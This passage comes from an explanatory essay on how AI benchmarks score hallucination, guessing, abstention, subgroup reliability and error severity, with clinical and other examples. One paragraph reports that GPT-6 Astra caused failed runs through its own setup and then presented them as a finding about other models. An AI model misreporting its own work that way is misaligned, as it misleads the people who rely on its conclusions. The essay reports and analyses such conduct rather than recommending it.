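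A second comparison reached the opposite result. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, asked 149 doctors to compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties. The systems were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For each system, they calculated

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

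On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7%, Claude −1.5%, Gemini −2.1% and GPT-5.5 −21.1%. OpenEvidence's largest lead was on source quality, at +38.8%.

The doctors in the main analysis saw only the text of the answers, without the citations, so their ratings don't answer the criticism about citations. Results were similar for a smaller group who did see them. The median comparison took about two minutes, which is too short to open several papers and check whether they support the claims. The ratings therefore show which answers seemed better sourced, not content grounding.

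The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement. The NYU questions came from clinicians using a GPT system, while Feng and colleagues used questions that doctors had typed into OpenEvidence. In both studies, the product whose users supplied the questions, or a closely related one, did well. OpenEvidence also ran the surveys and paid the doctors in the second study, though none of the researchers worked for the company. OpenEvidence still led on questions from HealthBench, but by a smaller margin.

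Neither comparison could reliably detect contextual errors, because the doctors judged each answer against the question as written. If the question about metformin had left out the patient's kidney function, an answer that assumed healthy kidneys could have received full marks.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested models on something closer to the care of particular patients, using 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice based on the patient's record. Specialists rated the benefit and harm of 4,249 possible actions in the specific case, so a treatment that would suit most patients could be rated harmful for this one. In tests that continued into June 2026, the models' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing.

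More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. An answer with an omission may contain no false statements, so it could get full marks on a fact-by-fact check.

Clinical tools that search the literature did better than the general models here too. But in a randomised study of 101 doctors, those with access to GPT-5.4 gave better advice than those using conventional resources, and the strongest general models on their own did better than either group.

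Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues also wrote 1,000 variants of the cases, changing details that should have made no difference to the advice. Every model did worse on the variants, and the general models' scores fell more than those of the clinical tools. Irrelevant details were therefore affecting the models' answers. The variants don't test whether the models would react to a detail that did matter, such as a fall in eGFR from 90 to 22, because the right advice never changed.

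## Does scoring by accuracy reward guessing, and would penalties expose contextual errors?

On any test scored by accuracy, medical or not, an abstention gets zero, just like a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that this scoring helps hallucinations persist, because a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. The paper appeared in *Nature*, and three of its four authors have worked for OpenAI. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and stating the deduction in the question. This makes good sense for guesses, but contextual errors often aren't guesses, because the model may be highly confident in a fact that belongs to another case.

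### Guessing never scores lower

Let p be the probability that a model's best answer to a question is right. The expected accuracy on that question is

if the model answers: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

if the model abstains: 0.

Answering never scores below abstaining, because p can't be negative, and it scores higher whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues add that p is always above zero if there is a finite list of plausible answers and one of them must be right. Abstaining is therefore never the best strategy, however small p is.

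OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses birthdays as an example. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero. A model that guessed the birthdays of 3,650 strangers would get, on average, 10 right and 3,640 wrong, but its accuracy would still be higher than that of a model that declined every question.

### How a penalty changes the best strategy

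Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points, a right answer earns 1 and an abstention still earns 0. The expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > t, where t = L / (1 + L).

With no penalty, the threshold t is 0, so the model should always guess. A penalty of 1 raises the threshold to 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%.

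A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 point for a right answer, t points for an abstention and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts them to the penalty version, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −L for an error, where L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues used abstention rewards in their main experiment because they are easier to explain. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

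### Two models on SimpleQA

OpenAI's post compares two of the company's smaller models on SimpleQA:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score with no penalty (accuracy) | 22 | 24 |
| Score with L = 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. With a penalty L of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini leads by 47 points. Any penalty above 2/49, or about 0.04, is enough to reverse the ranking, since 22 − 26L then exceeds 24 − 75L. But a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 with L = 1 and beat both models.

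Kalai and colleagues tested whether o4-mini, the older model, was more accurate than GPT-5-mini only because it guessed more often. On the ordinary questions, GPT-5-mini had an accuracy of 16.0% and o4-mini 20.6%. They then added a sentence telling the models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's non-answers fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often.

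Pushing GPT-5-mini to answer also raised its error rate, from 20.8% to 76.7%. It gave about ten more wrong answers for each additional right one, so it had mostly been declining the questions it was likely to get wrong.

### Why models have false answers to give

The scoring argument explains why a developer might tolerate guessing, but not why a model produces a convincing false birthday. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least about the share of training facts that appear exactly once.

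The idea comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many birthdays appear only once in a text, many others probably don't appear at all. A model that imitates the text will still supply dates about as often as the text does, and it will have to make up the missing ones because no pattern connects a person's name to their birthday.

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

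error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once, and w is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays). The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model gives answers it rates as likely and how often those answers occur in the training text.

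Suppose s is 20% and N is 100 million. The two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model must be wrong at least 18% of the time, less any miscalibration. With a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the minimum error rate drops below 8%.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The right answer to each question is random and unrelated to the other answers.
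- The training examples contain no falsehoods, though they may contain abstentions.
- There is only one way to write each answer.
- People ask the model the same mix of questions that appears in its training data.

The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the answer to each unseen question as if it were drawn after training. This doesn't affect the result, because the training data contains no information about that answer, and it makes clear that the model can't do better than chance. Kalai and colleagues admit that the last assumption in the list is unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when it doesn't hold.

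The bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors, though it would be badly calibrated, and later training can move a model part of the way towards that behaviour.

The bound also doesn't explain most contextual errors. Metformin's kidney limit is in the drug label, the guidelines and many textbooks, so the share of such facts that appear only once should be close to zero. Kalai and colleagues notice the same problem with references to books and articles, which models have often got wrong even though many documents repeat them. They suggest that the models represent this information poorly. They also prove a separate bound, closer to the metformin problem, for models too crude to distinguish two contexts that need different answers.

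### What the main leaderboards reward

The paper examines ten evaluations that four influential leaderboards used in mid-2025. They include the exam sets GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. Only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even there a guess may score higher. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way, but 5 or 6 to a fair response that contains factual errors or hallucinations.

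Some tests reward abstention. HELM, a large collection of evaluations, includes a bias test in which the right answer is often that nobody can tell from the information given, but HELM's main leaderboard doesn't use it. In its post, OpenAI argues that adding another hallucination test would achieve little because hundreds of accuracy tests would still reward guessing. It recommends rescoring the main tests instead.

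OpenAI disputes the view that hallucinations will disappear as accuracy approaches 100%. It says some questions will always be unanswerable, either because the information isn't available or because the question is ambiguous and needs clarifying. For example, a request for advice on metformin needs clarifying if it omits the patient's kidney function.

The paper shows that accuracy scores reward guessing, but it is less certain how strongly leaderboards influence developers. The paper doesn't measure how often a company has rejected a more careful model because of a lower score. Companies can evidently resist the incentive, since OpenAI itself released GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstains on half of SimpleQA and is slightly less accurate than its predecessor.

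Leaderboards have also started to change. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a scoring system for its Decision Index that gives each answer a score from 0 to 100. Right answers score above 50 and wrong answers below. Within each half, the score depends on the model's confidence, so a confident error scores lower than a hesitant one. The company also let models decline to answer questions in a multiple-choice version of Humanity's Last Exam.

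That test already reported a calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues object to using this as a measure of hallucination, because a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would score perfectly, while one that gave only right answers with 0% confidence would get the worst possible score.

### Telling the model the penalty

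When the penalty for errors is hidden, a model can't adjust its caution to match. Kalai and colleagues propose open rubrics, in which each question states how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. The same model could then guess freely under one rubric and abstain more often under another.

They tested whether open rubrics would make a simple method of reducing hallucinations more attractive to developers. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method was a consistency check:

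1. The model answers the question twice, independently.
2. The same model sees both answers and judges whether they agree.
3. If they agree, the system returns the first answer. If not, it returns "I don't know".

In the table, each cell gives the average score without the check and then with it. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | Rubric not stated, L = 0 | Rubric not stated, L = 1 | Rubric stated, L = 0 | Rubric stated, L = 1 |
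|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The difference between the first two columns is the error rate, so the check cut GPT-5's errors from about 44% of questions to 14%. But it also lowered accuracy for all four models, by seven points for GPT-5, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

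With the rubric stated, every score improved, but the gains of one or two points in the third column (L = 0) came from a different method than the check. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers and never abstain. Kalai and colleagues would reply that this is the advantage of an open rubric, since a system can choose the right method only if it knows the scoring.

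The second column also shows that a penalty favours the original check even when the penalty is hidden from the model. Stating the rubric also changes the model's behaviour. GPT-5 without the check scored 0.05 under a hidden penalty of 1 and 0.18 when told about the penalty. Claude's accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when the prompt told it to guess, so some of its apparent lack of knowledge was caution.

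Knowing the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the check and would have done better by declining every question. A negative score with L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the prompt had told it to answer only if it was more than 75% confident. The paper's 2025 preprint, *Why language models hallucinate*, describes a simpler example in which an open-source model was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

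Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rubric are closer to ordinary use. Such tests could also measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, if somebody sets suitable penalties. That ability matters in medicine, where a patient who asks about metformin won't state the penalty for a wrong answer. A good model should still be more careful with that question than with one about a film director.

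### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The best-known test that deducts points for errors is probably AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis runs. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models cannot use search. The prompt tells them that admitting ignorance or asking for more context is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so the rubric is only partly open.

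If a model gives c correct answers, p partly correct answers and i incorrect answers, and abstains a times, then

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

This is the scoring rule above with L = 1, so answering raises the expected score when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a later version could reduce the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the threshold to one third. Kalai and colleagues make a related criticism of scores like this one, arguing that a 50% threshold is better than none but isn't right for every question.

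Models have improved a lot since the first leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference between those two numbers implies that it gets about 12% of the questions wrong.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", defined as

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a).

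The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. OpenAI's post instead measures how often a model is wrong overall, dividing errors by all questions, and other researchers divide errors by attempted answers. For GPT-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA, the three methods give 33%, 26% and 54%.

The choice can reverse a comparison. Take two hypothetical models that each answer 100 questions:

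| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 20 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Abstained | 30 | 60 |
| Errors as a share of all questions | 20% | 20% |
| Errors as a share of answers not correct (Artificial Analysis) | 40% | 25% |
| Errors as a share of attempted answers | 29% | 50% |
| Index (L = 1) | 30 | 0 |

Both models give 20 wrong answers, but Model A answers more than twice as many questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' rate makes Model A look worse because its additional correct answers shrink the denominator.

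Something similar has happened with real models. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% and an index of 4.8, so it was wrong on about 31% of the questions, and its hallucination rate works out to about 49%. Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate, about 57%, even though it is wrong on only about 12% of the questions. The questions changed between the two versions of the test, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that scores on the two versions are mostly aligned.

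Readers can also easily mistake a hallucination rate for the share of all questions a model answers wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now has the lowest rate, and Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that it hallucinates "4.2% of the time". Voss also puts it among the models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. If so, the rate applies only to the remaining questions, at most 55% of the total, and the model answers at most about 2.3% of all questions wrongly.

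The rate is useful to a developer who wants to know whether a model abstains on questions it can't answer correctly, however many those are. A small model can do well, and LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the current list. In OpenAI's example, a small model with no Māori can simply say so, while a model with a little Māori has to estimate how reliable its answers are. But someone who wants to know how many false answers to expect needs errors as a share of all questions.

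The definition matters more now that the rate counts towards a prominent ranking. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current Intelligence Index gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. These two components add 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points to its overall score. If it then learns the answer to one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 80%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 57% to 60%. The two components now add 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00 points, so its overall score falls slightly even though it answers one more question correctly. Dividing errors by all questions would avoid this.

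### When a penalty exposes a contextual error

A penalty applies only to errors that the test elicits and the grader marks wrong. Let q be the share of items on which a model makes a contextual error, and let m be the share of those errors that the grader catches. Compared with a model that gets the same items right, the model loses

(1 + L) × q × m.

If either q or m is zero, no value of L makes a difference.

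AA-Omniscience keeps q low by design. Jackson and colleagues wanted each question to have a single correct answer and all the necessary context. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the revised version asked for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers dropped other ambiguous questions that they couldn't fix. This is the right policy for a test of knowledge, but it removes the questions on which a good model would ask which country or year the user meant. A model can still name a case from the wrong court, but the test can't distinguish that from any other wrong answer.

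A penalty for errors has no effect when the grader misses the error. If the answer key says "metformin" for a patient whose eGFR the question omits, a model that recommends the drug scores 1 and a model that asks for the eGFR scores 0, however large the penalty. An accurate citation of *Casey* also goes unpenalized if the grader doesn't check whether the ruling is still law.

Penalties do help when the test includes the deciding detail and the key takes it into account. In the hypothetical test of 1,000 diabetes patients, metformin is wrong for the 20 whose eGFR is below 30. Three models could then score as follows:

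| Model | Accuracy | L = 1 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends metformin to everyone | 98% | 96% | 80% |
| Recommends it to 980 and abstains on the other 20 | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Gets those 20 right but makes 20 harmless errors elsewhere | 98% | 96% | 80% |

The first and second models have the same accuracy, but a penalty of 9 puts their scores 18 points apart. This improves on accuracy alone, but the first and third models remain tied at every value of L because a uniform penalty counts dangerous and harmless errors equally.

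The penalty also probably wouldn't change the first model's behaviour. If that model ignores kidney function and is 98% confident in metformin for every patient, it is perfectly calibrated, since metformin is right for 98% of them. Its confidence is above the 90% threshold that a penalty of 9 sets, so its best strategy is to keep answering. Only a penalty above 49 would push the threshold past 98%, and the model would then decline to answer for all 1,000 patients, including the 980 it could have helped. To decline only for the 20 patients for whom metformin is wrong, it has to use the eGFR. A penalty gives developers a reason to train the model to do that, but doesn't by itself make the model able to do it.

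The consistency check has a similar weakness. It catches answers that vary between attempts, as made-up birthdays usually do. Errors from context distraction tend to recur almost every time, so both attempts would give the same wrong answer and the system would return it.

AA-Omniscience and the open-rubric experiment both score a request for a missing detail, such as the eGFR, the same as "I don't know". In a real conversation, the request takes the user one more message and can lead to the right drug, so it deserves more credit. Without that extra credit, asking scores higher than recommending metformin in this population only if the penalty is above 49. That may be reasonable for a drug that can cause fatal lactic acidosis, but it would be absurd for a question about an acronym. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a false claim about a lift's weight limit is worse than a made-up expansion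 of an abbreviation. Somebody who understands the consequences would therefore have to set the penalty for each kind of question.

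## What does an average score hide?

Even with the right penalty for each kind of question, a model's score depends on how many of each kind the test contains. A model that is good at ordinary questions but bad at questions where one detail decides the answer will score well on a test with few questions of the second kind.

### How the mix of items sets the score

Accuracy is a weighted mean. If items of kind k make up a share wₖ of the test, and the model is right on a share aₖ of them, then

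accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_K a_K,

where K is the number of kinds and the weights add up to 1.

Suppose a model is right on 98% of ordinary items but only 40% of context-dependent ones, which it can answer reliably only by using a deciding detail. If 3% of the items on a test are context-dependent, its accuracy is

0.97 × 98% + 0.03 × 40% = 96.3%.

If 30% of the questions that people really ask are context-dependent, the share it gets right is

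0.70 × 98% + 0.30 × 40% = 80.6%.

The test suggests about one wrong answer in 27, but users would get almost one in five. The mix can also decide which of two models comes out ahead:

| | Ordinary items | Context-dependent items | Score on the test (3% context-dependent) | Score in use (30% context-dependent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 40% | 96.3% | 80.6% |
| Model B | 96% | 80% | 95.5% | 91.2% |

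Model A wins on any test where fewer than about 4.8% of the items are context-dependent, and Model B wins on all the others.

These numbers are invented, and the true share of context-dependent questions surely varies by subject. But tests probably contain too few of these questions, because test writers tend to tidy up the tasks. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviews three benchmarks of professional work. In two of them, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, the model receives only the information it needs.

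The third, APEX-Agents, is messier. In one task, the model has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law. The folder it works from also contains privacy laws from outside the EU and files about an unrelated client, so the model could apply the wrong law or the wrong client's facts.

In February 2026, the best score on APEX-Agents was 30%. On GDPval, experts judged 74% of the best model's outputs to be at least as good as a professional's. The mess can't explain the whole gap, because the two benchmarks differ in many other ways. All three benchmarks give the model a single prompt and grade what it produces, so it can't ask anyone for a missing detail.

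### Scores for each subgroup

The simplest remedy is to publish the accuracy for each kind of item, so readers can see the 40%. Epoch AI does something like this with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an overall score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164, so a software company that chose by the overall score would pick the weaker model for its work.

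But small differences on such an index don't mean much. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 instead of 164, so Epoch's figures for a single model can differ by as much as the gap between the two models.

A stricter approach is to report the worst subgroup's score. Model A's is 40% whatever the mix of items, so a developer can't raise it by adding easy ones. In the hypothetical test of 1,000 diabetes patients, the model that recommends metformin to everyone scores 98% overall but 0% on the 20 patients whose eGFR is below 30.

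This works only if testers define the subgroup by the detail that matters. A breakdown by medical specialty, like the one in BRIDGE, would put all 1,000 patients in the same group and still show 98%. Before grouping the items, testers need some idea of which details a model might fail to use.

Subgroup scores are also much less precise. If a model is right on a share a of n independent items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

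1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n).

On a test of 1,000 items, Model A's overall score of 96.3% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. Its score of 40% on the 30 context-dependent items has a margin of about 18 points. To reduce that margin to 5 points, the testers would need about 370 context-dependent items. If those items remained 3% of the total, the whole test would need more than 12,000 items.

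It takes far less work to write 370 context-dependent items, score them separately and weight them appropriately in the average, but the work increases with every subgroup. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a new benchmark with 206 tasks in 11 fields, or about 19 per field. It reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the best model overall but bad at software engineering. If graders pass or fail each task, a score of around 50% on 19 tasks has a margin of error of more than 20 points. With so few tasks per field, a field-by-field comparison can reveal a serious weakness but can't reliably rank models with similar scores.

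The worst subgroup score usually understates the model's accuracy in that subgroup, because it is the lowest of many noisy scores. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time in each of 20 subgroups, and each subgroup has 30 items. There is a 78% chance that at least one subgroup will score 80% or less by chance. Before concluding that the model is weak in the lowest-scoring subgroup, testers should try it on new items of the same kind.

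### What a perfect score can't rule out

Suppose a model makes no errors on the items in a subgroup. Its true error rate, e, may still be above zero, because the chance of getting n independent items right is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is the one that satisfies

(1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small values of e, the solution is close to

e = 3 / n,

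because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A model that avoids metformin for all 20 test patients with an eGFR below 30 could therefore still get up to 15% of such patients wrong (14% by the exact formula). Testers would need 300 such patients with no errors to show that the error rate is below 1%, and 3,000 with no errors to show that it is below 0.1%. A few errors on a small set of critical cases are enough to show that a model is unsafe, but a perfect score on that set is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

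The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will meet in use. Three hundred rewordings of one patient's notes don't count as 300 independent trials. If the model understands the notes, it will probably get most of the rewordings right, and the result is little evidence of how it will do with the next patient.

### Right once or right every time

Running the same test several times can reveal something else that an average hides. Suppose a model has a probability p of completing a task, and each attempt is independent. Then over k attempts

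pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

is the chance that it succeeds at least once, and

pass^k = pᵏ

is the chance that it succeeds every time. Averaged over all the tasks in a test, pass^k is the all-runs score. With a single attempt the two measures are the same, and pass@1 is just ordinary accuracy.

Two models with the same accuracy can have very different results over four attempts:

| | Accuracy | pass@4 | pass^4 |
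|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 70% of tasks, always wrong on the rest | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Right 70% of the time on every task | 70% | 99% | 24% |

The better measure depends on whether someone can recognise a good answer. A programmer who can test each version of a program needs only one that works, so pass@4 is relevant. A patient who asks about a drug gets one answer and usually can't tell whether it's good, so pass^4 is closer to what matters.

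Context distraction tends to make a model repeat the same error on every run, so repeated runs don't expose it. The model that recommends metformin to everyone scores 98% on accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4, so a small gap between pass@4 and pass^4 doesn't prove that a model uses the details of a case.

### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark of easy questions that tests whether models get them right every time. In one example from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

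They built the benchmark in three steps:

1. They collected elementary mistakes by leading models that people had shared on social media, added questions from other sources to make a pilot set of 500, and sorted these into 23 basic skills.
2. They wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. It also had to be easy to explain and solvable without expert knowledge, and a failure had to look absurd.
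3. They expanded questions into families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout.

The finished benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families and covers 20 of the skills. Its main score, family pass^4, combines repeated runs with the variants. A model has to solve all four variants correctly across repeated attempts, as Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, describes it. With four attempts at each variant, the usual meaning of the 4, a family requires 16 correct answers:

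family pass^4 = (number of families with all 16 answers right) / (number of families).

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five had an accuracy of 96% to 98% on single attempts. They also scored 100% on family pass@4, the lenient version, which means each model succeeded at least once in every family. But their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%.

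These scores fit the 16-answer definition and rule out a four-answer one. If each family depended on four answers, a model that gets 4% of its answers wrong could fail at most 16% of families, but the lowest of the five failed 19.5%.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The figure would be 52% at 96% accuracy and 72% at 98%. The real family scores were well above this range, so the errors must have clustered in particular families.

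With sixteen answers for each of 136 families, a model with 97% accuracy gets about 65 of 2,176 answers wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, about 52 families would contain at least one. A family score of 85.8% means that only about 19 did, with an average of three or four errors in each. In such a family, the model may have failed on one variant in almost every attempt, or slipped occasionally on all four. The family score doesn't distinguish these cases, although a second attempt would help much more if the slips were occasional.

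This clustering also affects predictions about longer tasks. Rojas points out that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy could fail most tasks with many steps, because small error rates compound. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail a task with 23 independent steps more often than not. If errors cluster as they did here, the model would do better than that on tasks made up of steps it handles well, and much worse on tasks that repeatedly involve something it handles badly.

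Weaker models had far larger gaps. Among the 12 models the paper highlights, family pass^4 went as low as 18.6%, while family pass@4 never fell below 98.5%. The lenient score alone would make all 12 look nearly perfect.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already got wrong, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general. Because answers within a family are related, the effective sample is closer to 136 families than to 544 prompts. A score of around 86% on 136 families has a margin of error of about six points either way, so differences of a few points among the top models may be due to chance.

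The benchmark is also better evidence about reliability than about hallucination. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and Rojas reports that 31% involved a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounted objects. Only 58% of the prompts contain images, so images caused a disproportionate share of the errors. A model that miscounts mugs says something false because it misread a picture, whereas a model that recommends metformin at an eGFR of 22 may have read the notes correctly and failed to apply them. The remedies may also differ, since letting models think for longer helped much less on visual questions than on text.

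### Similar scores, different work

Two models with similar scores on a broad index can also perform very differently on the same work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index. But GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2, when graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six models fully met that standard on any task.

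The index covers a wide range of benchmarks, while the hand-graded tasks reflect the needs of one research organisation, so neither result refutes the other. Mantell and Stewart report that an earlier round had 11 tasks. With so few, large differences on two or three tasks could produce a 17-point gap. But a company that wanted help with similar research would learn much more from the hand-graded scores.

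Those scores are also averages, which can hide whether the work is usable. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average in the earlier round. They stress that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

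In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their limit on text length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. A report like that could meet many of the criteria for structure, method and presentation and still mislead anyone who relied on its conclusion.

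The choice of tasks also affects the average. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Removing it makes sense for finding out what models can't yet do, but it lowers the average, so 65% is not an estimate of how much of Epoch's work a model can handle.

A high average score can hide how rarely a model meets all of a task's criteria. On AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long office projects from Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5 met the highest share of the criteria of any model tested but met all of them on just 3% of the tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. Newer models have since replaced Fable 5, but some gap like this is almost inevitable when a task has many criteria. If a model meets each of 20 criteria 90% of the time, independently, it meets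 all 20 only 12% of the time.

Counting only complete successes also has a drawback, because a missed formatting rule lowers the score as much as a false conclusion does. A better score would distinguish serious failures from trivial ones.

### Weighting errors by severity

Some errors do far more harm than others, as in the example of the vomiting patient and the vomiting wife. Reiter therefore argues that a system with more errors overall can be the better choice if it makes fewer damaging ones.

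Researchers in several fields already grade errors by severity. Reiter cites medical work that separates critical errors from non-critical ones, a study of tourism texts that uses low, medium and high business impact, and a scheme for machine translation with neutral, minor and major errors. To turn such grades into a score, somebody has to decide how many minor errors are as bad as one critical error. If that number is c, then

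weighted errors = c × (critical errors) + (minor errors).

Suppose two hypothetical systems each summarise 100 consultations, and c is 10:

| | Critical errors | Minor errors | Total errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| System B | 4 | 2 | 6 | 42 |

System B makes fewer errors but does worse on the weighted count. The exact weight hardly matters in this example, since System A ranks higher for any value of c above 7/3. When a ranking depends on the weight, the testers should report that.

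Severity weights could also separate the two models in the diabetes example, which tied under every uniform penalty. If recommending metformin for a patient with an eGFR below 30 counts as 50 ordinary errors, the model that makes this recommendation 20 times has 1,000 weighted errors, while the model with 20 harmless errors has 20.

Severity can be hard to judge because it depends on the case. The wife's vomiting might matter a great deal if the doctor suspects that the couple ate something contaminated. A fixed list of critical errors would miss this, so graders need to know enough about each case to judge what a mistake would change.

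Critical errors are also rare, so measuring their rate reliably takes a large sample. The two systems above made five critical errors between them. If they were equally prone to such errors, chance would produce a split of four to one or more uneven over a third of the time. So 100 summaries don't give a hospital enough evidence to choose System A, even though the weighted scores look far apart.

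### The case for a single number

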